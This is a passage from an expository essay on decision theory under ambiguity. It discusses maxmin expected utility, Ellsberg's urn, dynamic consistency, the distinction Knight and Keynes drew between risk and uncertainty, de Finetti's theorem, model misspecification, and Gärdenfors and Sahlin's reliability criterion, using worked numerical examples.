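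A defender of the MMEU rule could say that the set of priors should reflect the spectator's own evidence and reasoning so far, whatever a perfect reasoner would conclude. The spectator could then keep 0.01 and 0.99 as its two credences and take the bet at 100:1. This answer is sensible, but the defender must then explain what belongs in the set. If Percy chose his range by asking what his credence ought to be, he has to say how much reasoning he was assuming.

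### Putting the caution into the utilities

A Bayesian can turn down a gamble that pays more money on average. Soares illustrates this with a die that has a thousand equally likely faces. He can take $100 whatever the die shows, or he can lose $898 if it shows a 1 and receive $101 otherwise. The gamble is worth a tenth of a cent more on average. (Soares puts the difference at $1, which is the total over all thousand faces.) He takes the sure $100, because losing $898 would hurt him more than the extra dollars would help.

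He then replaces the dollars with units of utility, keeping the numbers the same, and now takes the gamble without hesitation. The −898 already includes the pain of losing, any depression or lost work that follows, and any wish he has for his possible futures to be roughly equal. Someone who accepts those figures and is still reluctant has either counted the same harm twice or assigned the wrong numbers.

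With large enough sums, this kind of caution produces the same pattern as Percy's coin bets. Soares would refuse to pay $1,000,000 for a bet that pays $2,000,001 if a coin comes up heads, and he would refuse the same bet on tails. He would accept the two together, because the pair guarantees a gain of $1. He has a definite credence in heads throughout, and he refuses each bet on its own because losing a million dollars matters more to him than gaining a million.

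Percy's stakes are only 50 cents, too small for the declining value of extra money to explain his refusal. If an agent turned down an even chance of losing 50 cents or gaining 60, however much money it had, purely because each extra dollar was worth less to it than the one before, the value of an extra dollar would have to fall by at least a sixth for every $1.10 it gained. After it had gained $44, another dollar would be worth less than a thousandth as much as at the start, and nobody's interest in money fades that fast. A special dislike of losing could explain the refusal, but an agent with that dislike would also refuse the same bet on a coin it knew to be fair, which Percy accepts. He could win or lose the same sums with either coin, so the utilities of those sums can't explain why he treats the coins differently.

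The arithmetic is the same when the stakes are in utility instead of cents. If each bet has a stake of 50 units and returns 110 when it wins, any single credence in heads still makes at least one of the bets favourable. These figures are supposed to include everything Percy cares about. A Bayesian could still describe the outcomes more finely and say that Percy assigns a lower utility to "losing a bet with unknown odds" than to "losing a bet with known odds", but if anyone may add such a term whenever a choice doesn't fit, expected utility theory no longer rules anything out. Utilities can therefore express caution about how bad an outcome would be, but not about how well the agent knows the chances.

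This wouldn't trouble Soares, who thinks Percy ought to accept at least one of the bets. He holds that anyone who seems better off not maximizing expected utility has applied the label "utility" to the wrong thing. For bets with known chances, he has the support of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences among such bets meet a few conditions acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Percy can meet those conditions, and if the thousand-sided die is fair, he takes the gamble in utility just as Soares does. But the theorem doesn't cover a coin of unknown bias. To show that Percy must have a single credence about the coin, Soares needs a further premise, such as the Savage axiom that most of Ellsberg's respondents violated, and Percy rejects that premise.

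Soares also makes a more practical argument, that Percy's caution keeps him from making money. Suppose both are offered the heads bet on many coins whose biases average out. Soares gains about 5 cents per toss and Percy gains nothing. If all the coins favor tails as strongly as Percy fears, Soares loses 6 cents per toss, but only until he notices the pattern and stops. This is a good reason to bet over a long series, but a weaker one when the agent chooses only once and has no record to learn from.

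Soares concedes that the MMEU rule may be useful to people, who are overconfident, underestimate how long projects will take, and often confuse what they expect with the best that could happen. Almost every real choice involves money, time or friendship, and nobody has converted those into utilities correctly. People usually take the "worst case" to mean losing the bet, whereas an ideal agent would have to include the possibility that the laws of physics are about to change for the worse. A rule of thumb that makes people think about losing could correct some of these errors. Soares would drop the rule for an agent that had no biases and knew its own utilities.

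### Choosing in stages

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein tried to show that someone with Ellsberg's preferences would reject those preferences on reflection. They borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person who made it doesn't regret it after seeing it analyzed, with no new information. Many people, for example, judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone, and they are embarrassed when someone explains the mistake. Savage was not embarrassed by his answers about Ellsberg's urn, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people like him should be, once they see what the same preferences lead to when choices come in stages.

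Their example works just as well with Ellsberg's own urn, in which a third of the balls are red. The agent first decides whether to pay a cost *S*, which it cannot recover. It then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 10 units of utility if it paid *S* and nothing if it didn't. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent bets on red or black, and a correct bet earns 10 units whether or not it paid *S*.

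The agent can compare four plans before it begins. If it pays and then bets on black, it wins on black or yellow, which have a combined chance of exactly 2/3. If it pays and then bets on red, it wins on red or yellow, which have a combined chance that might be as low as 1/3.

| Plan | Lowest expected utility | If *S* = 3 | If *S* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, bet on red | 10/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
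| Don't pay, bet on black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay, bet on red | 10/3 − *S* | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Pay, bet on black | 20/3 − *S* | 3.67 | 2.67 |

Under the MMEU rule, the agent pays and bets on black if the cost is 3, but declines to pay and bets on red if the cost is 4. An agent that sticks to this plan after learning that the ball isn't yellow bets on black if it has paid and on red if it hasn't. The urn, the news and the gain from a correct bet are the same in both cases, so the bet depends only on whether the agent has already paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that economics teachers work hard to train students to ignore costs they can't recover.

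A defender could reply that the agent bets on black because paying also bought it a prize on yellow, not because of the money. That prize made black attractive, because any shortage of black balls would mean more yellow ones. This describes the plan fairly. But once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, that prize can no longer protect it against anything, and the agent still bets on black because of it.

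An agent that doesn't feel bound by its plans has a different problem. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it updates every prior in its set. Red now has a chance of at least 1/3, while black might have none, so the agent bets on red even if it paid 3 units intending to bet on black.

Suppose next that yellow pays 10 whichever bet the agent makes, and that the bets and any information are free. The agent can bet on red or black immediately, or first hear whether the ball is yellow. If it doesn't listen, it bets on black, and its lowest expected utility is 6.67. It knows that if it listens, it will bet on red. That plan amounts to a bet on "red or yellow", whose lowest expected utility is only 3.33. So it refuses the free information, and would give up as much as 3.33 units to avoid hearing it.

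Percy would do the same with news that has no bearing on his coin. Suppose a second, fair coin decides whether he gets the heads bet or the tails bet, and he has to accept or refuse before he sees the result. He accepts, because his expected gain is 5 cents whatever the bias of the first coin. If he sees the result first, he refuses whichever bet he gets, so he would pay almost 5 cents not to see it.

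An agent that fails to foresee its change of mind does even worse. It can take a free bet on "red or yellow" or pay a fee of 0.1 to play the game in which it hears the news and then chooses. It pays the fee because it intends to bet on black, but after hearing the news it switches to red. It ends up with the same bet on "red or yellow" that it could have had for free, so it is 0.1 worse off whatever the color of the ball.

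People sometimes have good reasons to restrict their own future choices. A player in a game may do so to influence an opponent, and a smoker may flush away cigarettes because the craving will return whatever they decide. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that neither reason applies to an agent facing the urn, because the agent constructed its set of priors to help it think and can change that set if it finds itself paying to remain ignorant.

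Al-Najjar and Weinstein also cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, in which about 80 percent of subjects were averse to ambiguity. Some subjects correctly treated a two-stage lottery with known chances as equivalent to the single-stage lottery you get by multiplying the chances. Of these, 96 percent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 percent of the rest were averse to it. They take this as evidence that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. The association is striking, but it doesn't show that the subjects who couldn't multiply the chances would have stopped being averse to ambiguity if someone had taught them how. Savage, for example, knew how to multiply them and was still averse to ambiguity.

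### What the replies cost

The published version of the critique, *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), drew several replies. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, grants that the examples are correct and denies that they are embarrassing. In his account, a theorist would like to have three things:

- freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity
- consequentialism, which means that the agent decides by looking only at what can still happen
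- dynamic consistency, which means that the agent is willing to carry out the plan it judged best at the start

No agent can have all three in full. Savage defined a preference between two bets "given that the ball isn't yellow" by supposing that both bets pay the same on yellow and asking which one the agent prefers. This works only if changing the shared payment doesn't change the answer, but most of Ellsberg's respondents preferred red when yellow paid nothing and black when it paid the prize. So their original preferences don't determine which bet is better once yellow is excluded. The agent that sticks to its plan has given up consequentialism, and the agent that refuses the news has given up dynamic consistency.

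Siniscalchi himself prefers to give up dynamic consistency and have the agent plan around its own future choices. He says such an agent doesn't dislike information. If it could hear the news and still commit to betting on black, it wouldn't care whether it listened. It refuses the news because it couldn't carry out its plan after listening, and it values being able to do that more than the news. The explanation is coherent, but the agent still pays to keep facts from its later self, which has the same goals and knows more.

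Siniscalchi adds that embarrassment is subjective. If an agent has thought carefully about its preferences and still endorses them, a theorist who objects is only reporting their own preference. By this standard, Percy isn't irrational, and neither is a Bayesian who is embarrassed by Percy's choices and rejects his rule. Siniscalchi doesn't rely on introspection alone, however. He rejects the agent that fails to foresee its change of mind, because it can end up with less whatever happens.

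Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up consequentialism and have the agent discard the priors that would make it abandon its plan. After paying 3 units and hearing that the ball isn't yellow, the agent drops every prior that originally gave black a chance below 1/6. After the update, its remaining priors give black a chance between 1/3 and 2/3, which makes it indifferent between black and red. Dropping slightly more priors makes it prefer black. If it hadn't paid, it would keep all its priors, and black's chance would range from 0 to 2/3. The agent therefore draws different conclusions from the same news depending on what it had planned. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings, but replies that the purpose of the approach is to let the past affect later preferences.

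In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002), the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency by restricting which sets of priors an agent may have. They fix in advance the order in which the agent will learn things, and they require the set to be "rectangular". If one prior in a rectangular set gives some chance that the ball isn't yellow, and another gives some chance that it's red if it isn't yellow, the set also contains a prior that combines those two chances. They prove that an agent that follows the MMEU rule at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes's rule.

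The set of priors that matches Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. Under one prior, there are no black balls, so the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3. Under another, there are no yellow balls, so the chance of red given "not yellow" is 1/3. Multiplying these chances gives red a chance of 1/9, but every prior in the set gives it 1/3. To become consistent, the agent has to add this combination and all the others to the set.

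| Bet paying 10 | Lowest expected utility, original set | Lowest expected utility, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Black or yellow | 6.67 | 0 |

With the enlarged set, the agent still prefers red to black, but it now also prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". This removes both the pattern that Ellsberg found and the conflict between the plan and the later choice. But the agent now treats the chance of drawing red as ambiguous, anywhere from 1/9 to 1, although it knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. If it were instead going to learn whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular and it could keep the known chance. So the line between ambiguity and ordinary risk depends on both what the agent knows and the order in which it expects to receive news. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge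 that requiring dynamic consistency may be limiting, but they think it is intuitive in a wide range of situations.

Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replied that many of the key criticisms don't apply to quite a few of the newer models of ambiguity, and that the critics focus too narrowly on Ellsberg's examples. In one of these, the "smooth" model, which Mukerji helped to develop, the agent assigns a probability to each distribution in its set. It gives extra weight to those under which an act does badly instead of going by the single lowest result, so it is less extreme than Percy. But Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found that this model too can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency only under a condition similar to Epstein and Schneider's. Siniscalchi's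 argument would lead us to expect this, since the conflict arises from Ellsberg's pattern of preference and not from the formula that produces it. A newer model might avoid some of the examples, but if it allows that pattern without restriction, it has to give up one of the two properties.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agreed with the critics that theories of ambiguity aversion had failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. He proposed that an agent facing ambiguity should look for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. In his view, which choices are robust depends on the context, so the agent can legitimately violate the usual conditions of consistency between choices. This defense of caution gives up some of the conditions that the MMEU rule was meant to preserve.

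A Bayesian agent avoids these problems. It can plan ahead, ignore what it has already spent and use free information, and its later choices will agree with its plan. But it needs a single credence to start with. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit the founders of the ambiguity literature with pointing out that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form one. Percy's evidence about his coin favors neither side, so one half is an obvious choice. If his range had been from 0.3 to 0.8, Soares would have told him to use the middle, 0.55, unless he had reason to think the range was skewed. But that number depends on where Percy put the ends of the range, and the advice doesn't cover how to choose them.

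## Known chances as the dividing line

Percy gambles on a coin he knows to be fair but guards against the worst case when he doesn't know the coin's bias. The oldest proposal for telling ordinary risk from ambiguity extends this distinction to every uncertainty. An uncertainty counts as ordinary risk when symmetry, past frequencies or a known mechanism fixes the chances, and as ambiguity when nothing does. Writers usually credit the idea to Knight and Keynes, although neither recommended a worst-case rule for risk or for ambiguity.

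### What Knight and Keynes wrote

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why businesses make profits. Under perfect competition, he argued, a cost that everyone can foresee ends up in the price. A champagne producer who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting counts the loss as an expense, like wages. Nobody can foresee whether one building will burn, but an insurer that covers thousands can predict roughly how many will. Profit must therefore come from hazards that nobody can turn into a fixed cost by grouping cases together.

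Knight distinguished three ways to arrive at a probability. With a perfect die, people can calculate it from the symmetry of the faces, without throwing the die. To find the chance that a building will burn, they have to count how many buildings have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because too few cases are similar enough to count, so he relies on an estimate. Knight used "risk" for the die and the fires, and "uncertainty" for the factory.

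Symmetric information about two outcomes may not be enough to make their chances known. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, black and white in unknown proportion. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, point out that a person's information about the two colors is completely symmetric, which might suggest that the chance of black is exactly one half. If that counted as a known chance, Ellsberg's urns would contain no ambiguity. Knight's account of games of chance offers a reason not to count it. He held that people know there is no reason to expect a fair coin to land heads rather than tails. With the urn, they are unaware of any reason to expect one color over the other, but a reason may exist, since the balls could be mostly black.

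Knight thought that a person who knew only that an urn held red and black balls would have to bet as if the colors were equally likely, and he did not conclude that anyone should be more cautious about the urn. In a single case, he wrote, there is "no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty, because people turn their estimate into a fraction and treat it like any other probability. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) follows a 1987 paper by the economists LeRoy and Singell in reading Knight's distinction as one between having and lacking objective probabilities. Knight assumed that people have credences either way. He also thought that their actions depend as much on their confidence in an opinion as on how favorable the opinion is, which comes close to Ellsberg's later idea. But he used the distinction to separate what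 an insurer can pool from what it can't, which is not how a defender of the MMEU rule uses it.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote that roulette isn't uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. For a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years, he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". In his earlier theory, which Machina and Siniscalchi summarize, a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and some pairs of probabilities can't be ranked. Someone setting out for a walk may be unable to call rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. A set of priors that runs from below one half to above it represents this state of mind better than a single credence. Yet Keynes added that the need to act compels people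 to behave as if they had multiplied every advantage by its probability and added up the results, as a Bayesian would.

Knight and Keynes also thought of uncertainty as a matter of degree. Knight found "all gradations" between a perfectly uniform group of cases and a unique judgment, and doubted that either extreme occurs in practice. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, likewise says that Keynes treated measurable risk as a special case. An agent that applies one rule to risk and another to ambiguity has to draw a line somewhere in this range, and neither Knight nor Keynes proposed where.

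### Which cases to count

Gilboa and Marinacci imagine a couple, John and Lisa, both 70-year-old smokers with the same cholesterol and blood pressure. In May 2010, five online calculators put John's risk of heart disease over the next ten years at 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 percent. Lisa's figures ran from 11 to 27 percent. Suppose John can pay $400 for a policy that pays $1,000 if he develops the disease. The policy returns $250 on average at the lowest figure and $530 at the highest, so whether it is a favourable bet depends on which calculator he used.

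These estimates rest on data from many patients, so they should supply known chances if any statistics do. If John treats the whole range from 25 to 53 percent as ambiguous, then most insurance also involves ambiguity, including the fire insurance that Knight used as his model of risk. If John instead picks one calculator and calls its figure the known chance, he has drawn the line between risk and ambiguity himself by choosing that calculator.

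One person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Narrower groups often give better guidance. Knight mentions that American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population of the United States. This is weak evidence about the climate, because that population includes people of every age. Insurers therefore keep dividing their classes into smaller ones. Knight thought this led to a paradox. If people were exactly alike and lived in identical circumstances, they would presumably all die at once or all survive, just as dice thrown identically would land identically. The only chances left in a perfectly uniform class would be 0 and 1.

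Knight responded that the remaining differences between throws of a die are indeterminate, not merely unknown. That might justify stopping at one sixth for the die, but not at any particular figure for a house, since an inspector could usually improve the estimate by looking at the wiring.

A European war or an unusual factory doesn't belong to any obvious class. An agent that applies the proposal strictly has to treat all such events as ambiguous, including many of the things people most need to decide about. Knight noted that anyone can form a class by defining similarity loosely enough, for instance by grouping all factory extensions together, but he could hardly imagine a manufacturer relying on such a class.

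Knight also described a more promising class, one person's past judgments. If the things a manufacturer calls 80 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time, that record supports his next judgment, even about something that has never happened before. Knight thought that businesses constantly assess people this way when hiring and promoting. But the manufacturer could apply the same record to almost anything he has an opinion about, which would leave very little ambiguity. He would also have to decide whether his record on factories is a reason to trust his judgment about wars.

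### Horse races and roulette wheels

Economic theorists usually avoid these questions by stating some of the chances in the description of the problem. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) explains the standard way to do this, which comes from a 1963 paper by the statistician Frank Anscombe and the economist Robert Aumann. A roulette lottery awards prizes with stated chances. In a horse lottery, the result depends on which horse wins, and nobody states the horses' chances. An act assigns a roulette lottery to each horse, so the agent spins one wheel if Bluebell wins and a different one if Comet wins.

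Anscombe and Aumann wanted to show that the agent has a single credence that each horse will win, and they used the wheel to measure it. If the agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if Bluebell wins and a wheel that pays $100 with chance 0.3, its credence that Bluebell will win is 0.3. To ensure that these credences obey the laws of probability, they assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility on the wheel, even when the prizes are tickets for the horse race. They also assumed that the agent doesn't care whether the wheel or the race comes first.

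Percy can't meet both conditions. When a fair coin chooses between his heads bet and his tails bet, he values the mixture at 5 cents if he averages over the fair coin first, but at −6 cents if he values each bet first. Anscombe and Aumann's agent has to get the same value either way, which forces it to have a single credence.

Gilboa and Schmeidler dropped that requirement but kept the wheel. In their version, the MMEU rule becomes

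MMEU value of *a* = min over *p* in *C* of Σₛ *p(s)* × [Σₓ *rₛ(x)* × *u(x)*]

where *rₛ(x)* is the chance of prize *x* on the wheel that the agent spins in state *s*. The minimum covers only *p*, the probabilities of the horses. The agent never looks for the worst *rₛ*, because those chances are part of the act. So it treats as ordinary risk whatever the theorist put on the wheel.

If a theorist treated fewer uncertainties as known chances, the modelled agent would choose differently. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, consider a bet on drawing a black ball from an urn with 99 black balls and 1 white ball, and the same bet on an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white balls. Under Wald's maximin rule the two bets are equally good, because either could lose. To make the agent prefer the first urn, the theorist has to present the draws as lotteries with known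 chances.

Theorists can define mixtures of acts without assuming a roulette wheel or any other device with known chances. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2003) defines them from the agent's own preferences and shows that they obey the same algebra as mixtures made with known chances. A theorem about ambiguity that uses mixtures is therefore no evidence that known chances separate ambiguity from ordinary risk.

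### Parameters and samples

Statisticians treat the value of a parameter as ambiguous and the data it generates as ordinary risk. Each possible parameter value is a model that fixes the chance of every state, and the agent applies the MMEU rule with these models as its set of priors. The doctor planning a trial did this when she treated only the new treatment's success rate as ambiguous.

Suppose a champagne producer has bought bottles from a new supplier. If the glass is good, 5 percent of the bottles will burst, and if it is poor, 20 percent will. A bottle that survives earns $10 and one that bursts costs $20, while selling the wine in bulk earns $3 a bottle. With good glass, bottling earns 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $20 = $8.50 a bottle on average. With poor glass, it earns 0.80 × $10 − 0.20 × $20 = $4. Even $4 is more than $3, so the producer bottles the wine. A full maximin agent would sell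 in bulk, because every bottle might burst.

Wald's risk function lists an act's expected result under each model. Stoye (2011) derived several rules for this setting, including Bayesianism, minimax, Hurwicz's mixture and minimax regret, from conditions on preference. He found that certainty-independence, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had needed for the MMEU rule, isn't crucial to characterizing minimax here. The stronger von Neumann–Morgenstern independence condition selects minimax regret over maximin utility. All of these rules use ordinary expected utility within each model and differ only in how they combine the models. Stoye's axioms can therefore help an agent choose a rule for ambiguity once it has decided what belongs in a model.

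That decision matters because the producer could instead use more detailed models, each specifying exactly which bottles will burst. Every chance within a model would then be 0 or 1, so taking expectations would make no difference and he would again be using maximin. This is another form of Knight's paradox about perfectly uniform classes. The producer therefore needs a reason to use models that specify how often bottles burst but not which ones.

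### What endless observation would leave open

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti denied that objective chances exist, but a theorem he proved in the 1930s suggests such a reason. Call a sequence of trials exchangeable if the agent's credence in any string of results depends only on how many successes it contains, so that heads-heads-tails is exactly as probable as tails-heads-heads. If the sequence could continue forever, de Finetti proved, the agent's credence in a particular string of *n* tosses with *k* heads must have the form

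∫ *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(*p*)

The agent reasons as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias *p*, with μ giving the weight on each possible value. De Finetti could interpret *p* as the share of heads in an endless run of tosses, without assuming any objective chance.

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to *p* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.6. Its credence in heads on the first toss is 0.5. After ten heads in a row, its credence that *p* is 0.6 is about 0.98, and its credence in another head is about 0.597. More tosses could settle which value is right, but the agent would still be unsure about every toss to come. It can therefore treat the long-run share of heads, which endless observation would reveal, as ambiguous, and the uncertainty that would remain after that as ordinary risk.

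The requirement that the sequence be endless is necessary. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black, and the agent draws both without putting the first back. Red-black and black-red are equally probable, so the order doesn't matter, but the agent knows the second ball's color after drawing the first.

De Finetti's agent has a single μ and so is a Bayesian. Al-Najjar and Luciano de Castro proved a related result in 2014 that starts from preferences instead. If reordering the trials never changes how the agent ranks acts, then under some standard conditions it only needs to consider each act's expected utility at each value of the parameter. Tommaso Denti and Luciano Pomatto (2022) gave axioms for a version of the smooth model in which the agent believes that data could identify the true distribution, so its ambiguity concerns only what it could in principle find out.

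With this criterion, Caul could explain why it treats the players' abilities as ambiguous and an upset as ordinary risk. If Anabel and Zara played forever, and the order of the results carried no information, Caul could learn from their record who is better but could not predict which matches the weaker player would win. The criterion also fits the majority's answer to Ellsberg's problem. Repeatedly drawing a ball from the urn and putting it back would eventually reveal how many are black, but not the color of the next one.

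De Finetti's criterion also helps with a coin that someone has tossed and covered. If only physical chances count, heads had a chance of one half before the toss and now has a chance of either 0 or 1. An agent that guards against the worse of these two possibilities would refuse a bet it had wanted before the toss, though it has learned nothing since, as with the tennis match that was already over. On de Finetti's criterion, the covered coin is still ordinary risk, because the agent could see an endless series of other covered coins uncovered and know no more about this one.

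But lifting the cup is an observation too, and it would remove the uncertainty at once. The agent therefore has to decide which observations count, and where the line falls depends on that decision. Machina and Siniscalchi mention uncertainty about the millionth digit of pi. If the agent may look only at other digits, it will find each digit about a tenth of the time and can treat the millionth as a fair ten-way lottery. If it may run a program that computes the digit, no risk remains. The question is harder for a European war, because the agent has to imagine the repetitions and choose what stays the same in each.

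### Believing that the trials are alike

The agent may not have enough evidence to believe that the order of events is irrelevant. Gilboa and Marinacci observe that nobody can assume that revolutions and financial crises are independent of what happened before. A bank that has been through one crisis may behave differently in the next. If it does, the order matters and de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply.

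Even when the agent knows of no difference between the trials, it may doubt that they are alike. Larry Epstein and Kyoungwon Seo made this distinction in their 2010 paper *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*. Suppose the agent tosses two coins from different mints and thinks that each has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. It has no reason to prefer a bet on "first heads, second tails" to a bet on "first tails, second heads". But its view of tossing a fair third coin to decide between the two bets depends on whether it thinks the first two coins might have different biases.

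| What the agent believes | Lowest chance of winning either bet | Lowest chance of winning the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Both coins have the same bias | 24% | 24% |
| Each coin may have its own bias | 16% | 24% |

If the biases can differ, the bet on "first heads, second tails" does worst when the chance of heads is 0.4 for the first coin and 0.6 for the second. The mixture hedges against this, so the agent strictly prefers it. If the biases must be the same, the mixture offers no advantage. A Bayesian can't separately express doubt about whether the biases are the same. Once it regards an endless sequence of tosses as exchangeable, its credences take de Finetti's form, and it has to reason as if every toss had the same bias.

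The agent with doubts can't separate ambiguity from ordinary risk by asking what endless observation would reveal, because if every toss may have its own bias, the earlier tosses need not be any guide to the next. It must first be confident that the trials are alike. Knight made a similar point about statistics in general, that expecting past proportions to continue requires a judgment that can't be drawn from the proportions themselves. Evidence can change that judgment. If a coin lands heads 500 times and then tails 500 times, almost anyone would stop believing that the order is irrelevant. But no finite record can prove that the next trial will resemble the earlier ones, so the agent still has to decide how much resemblance to assume.

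### When every model may be wrong

An agent that considered only two possible chances of heads, 0.4 and 0.6, would never assign heads a probability above 0.6, even after a million heads in a row. Most people would have concluded long before then that neither value was right. The economist Lars Peter Hansen, alone and with Massimo Marinacci, therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: risk within a model, ambiguity about which model is right, and misspecification, the possibility that none of the models considered is right. Ilke Aydogan and colleagues found in an experiment that people treat all three differently when making choices.

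Hansen and Marinacci, with Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and Fabio Maccheroni, proposed a rule for an agent that worries about misspecification. It starts from a set *Q* of models it takes seriously, but it also considers every other distribution *p*, with a penalty for being far from the nearest model:

Value of *a* = min over *p* of [Σₛ *p(s)* × *u(a, s)* + λ × min over *q* in *Q* of *R(p, q)*]

The distance *R(p, q)* is relative entropy, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. For a coin it equals *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). The weight λ measures how much the agent trusts its models. If λ is very large, the penalty for departing from *Q* is so heavy that the agent follows the MMEU rule. As λ approaches zero, the agent's rule approaches maximin over the states its models allow.

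The table applies this rule to a 50-cent bet on heads that returns $1.10.

| Trust in the models (λ) | Value if the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6 | Value if the only model is a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | −6.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 1,000 | −7.4 cents | 3.5 cents |
| 100 | −19.0 cents | −9.4 cents |
| 1 | −49.5 cents | −49.3 cents |

With λ at 100, the agent refuses a favourable bet on a coin that it models as fair. The average payoff plus the penalty is lowest when heads has a chance of about 25 percent, where the bet loses 22.5 cents on average and the penalty adds back 13.1. An agent that doubts its models therefore also becomes cautious about uncertainty inside them, which counted as ordinary risk under the proposal.

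A defender could exempt the fair coin because its chances are known, and apply the penalty only to doubtful models. This seems reasonable for a coin from a reputable mint, but the agent must then also separate the models it trusts completely from those it doesn't, and the champagne producer's figures of 5 and 20 percent could belong to either group.

Giacomo Lanzani has suggested a model in which the agent's concern about misspecification weakens when one of its own models explains past observations well and grows when none of them does. Someone who had watched 10,000 tosses of a coin, and found about half of them heads with no pattern in the order, would gamble on it more freely than someone who had only heard that it was fair. Both would put the chance of heads at one half, but the first would have more evidence for it.

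## Strength of evidence as the dividing line

The person who watched 10,000 tosses and the person who only heard that the coin was fair differ in how much evidence they have. An agent that sorts chances into known and unknown has to treat the two cases alike or set a threshold of evidence between them. Gärdenfors and Sahlin built such a threshold into their version of the MMEU rule. In their view, an agent should guard against a probability distribution only if the agent's evidence leaves that distribution credible.

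### Ranking distributions by reliability

The procedure dates from a 1982 paper. In *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983), Gärdenfors and Sahlin went on to compare it with experimental evidence on ambiguity. The philosopher Weirich sets out the steps in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*. The agent first lists every probability distribution that its information doesn't exclude. The probabilities are objective chances relative to the information that someone could practically obtain, so a past event can still have a chance between 0 and 1 if nobody can check what happened.

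The agent then ranks the distributions by epistemic reliability, which depends on how much evidence supports each one and how good that evidence is. A distribution based on careful statistical tests is more reliable than one based on guesswork. The agent chooses a minimum level of reliability, discards every distribution below it, and applies the MMEU rule to the rest.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin consider a tennis bet that wins 30 if a particular player wins and loses 20 otherwise, so it is favourable if her chance of winning is above 0.4. In match A, the spectator knows both players well, and the only probability reliable enough to keep is 0.5. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5, so she accepts. In match B, she knows nothing about the players, and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are all reliable enough to keep. These give expected values of −7.5, 5 and 17.5. She judges the bet by the lowest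 of these and refuses.

If she had demanded enough reliability that only the even chance passed, she would have accepted the bet on match B too. Gärdenfors and Sahlin let the required level depend on her appetite for what they call epistemic risk, the risk of discarding the correct distribution, so two spectators with identical evidence can set different levels. Their procedure still explains more than earlier ones did. Hurwicz had considered agents that apply worst-case reasoning to a restricted class of distributions, and Ellsberg's formula uses the lowest expected utility over the distributions that still seem reasonable to the agent, but neither explained how an agent should choose these distributions. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's spectator can give evidence for how she ranks the distributions by reliability, although she can't give evidence for the level she requires.

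Weirich objects that the procedure lets the spectator decide how much epistemic risk to take, but not how cautiously to choose once she has her set of distributions. The MMEU rule then requires her to judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the set, however much she likes to gamble. She can be bolder only by discarding distributions that she has some reason to take seriously.

Weirich prefers a rule that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, under which an act is rational if it has the highest expected utility on at least one distribution in the set. For match B, betting is best at 0.5 and declining is best at 0.25, so the spectator may do either. The set can then represent her evidence alone. If she dislikes taking risks on poor information, he counts that dislike as part of each outcome and lowers the outcome's utility.

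But Good's rule gives her little guidance, and it can lead to a sure loss. Suppose the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, and two tickets cost 59 cents each. One pays $1 if it rains, and the other pays $1 if it doesn't. The rule permits buying either ticket, because each is worth 60 cents at one end of the range. An agent that buys both pays $1.18 for $1. Weirich answers that an agent should take into account the bets it has already made. That doesn't seem to be enough if the agent values every cent equally, because at a rain chance of 0.4 the second ticket is worth 60 cents whatever the agent already holds, so the rule still permits buying it. Only an agent that considers both purchases together would notice the loss.

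### What it means for a probability to be reliable

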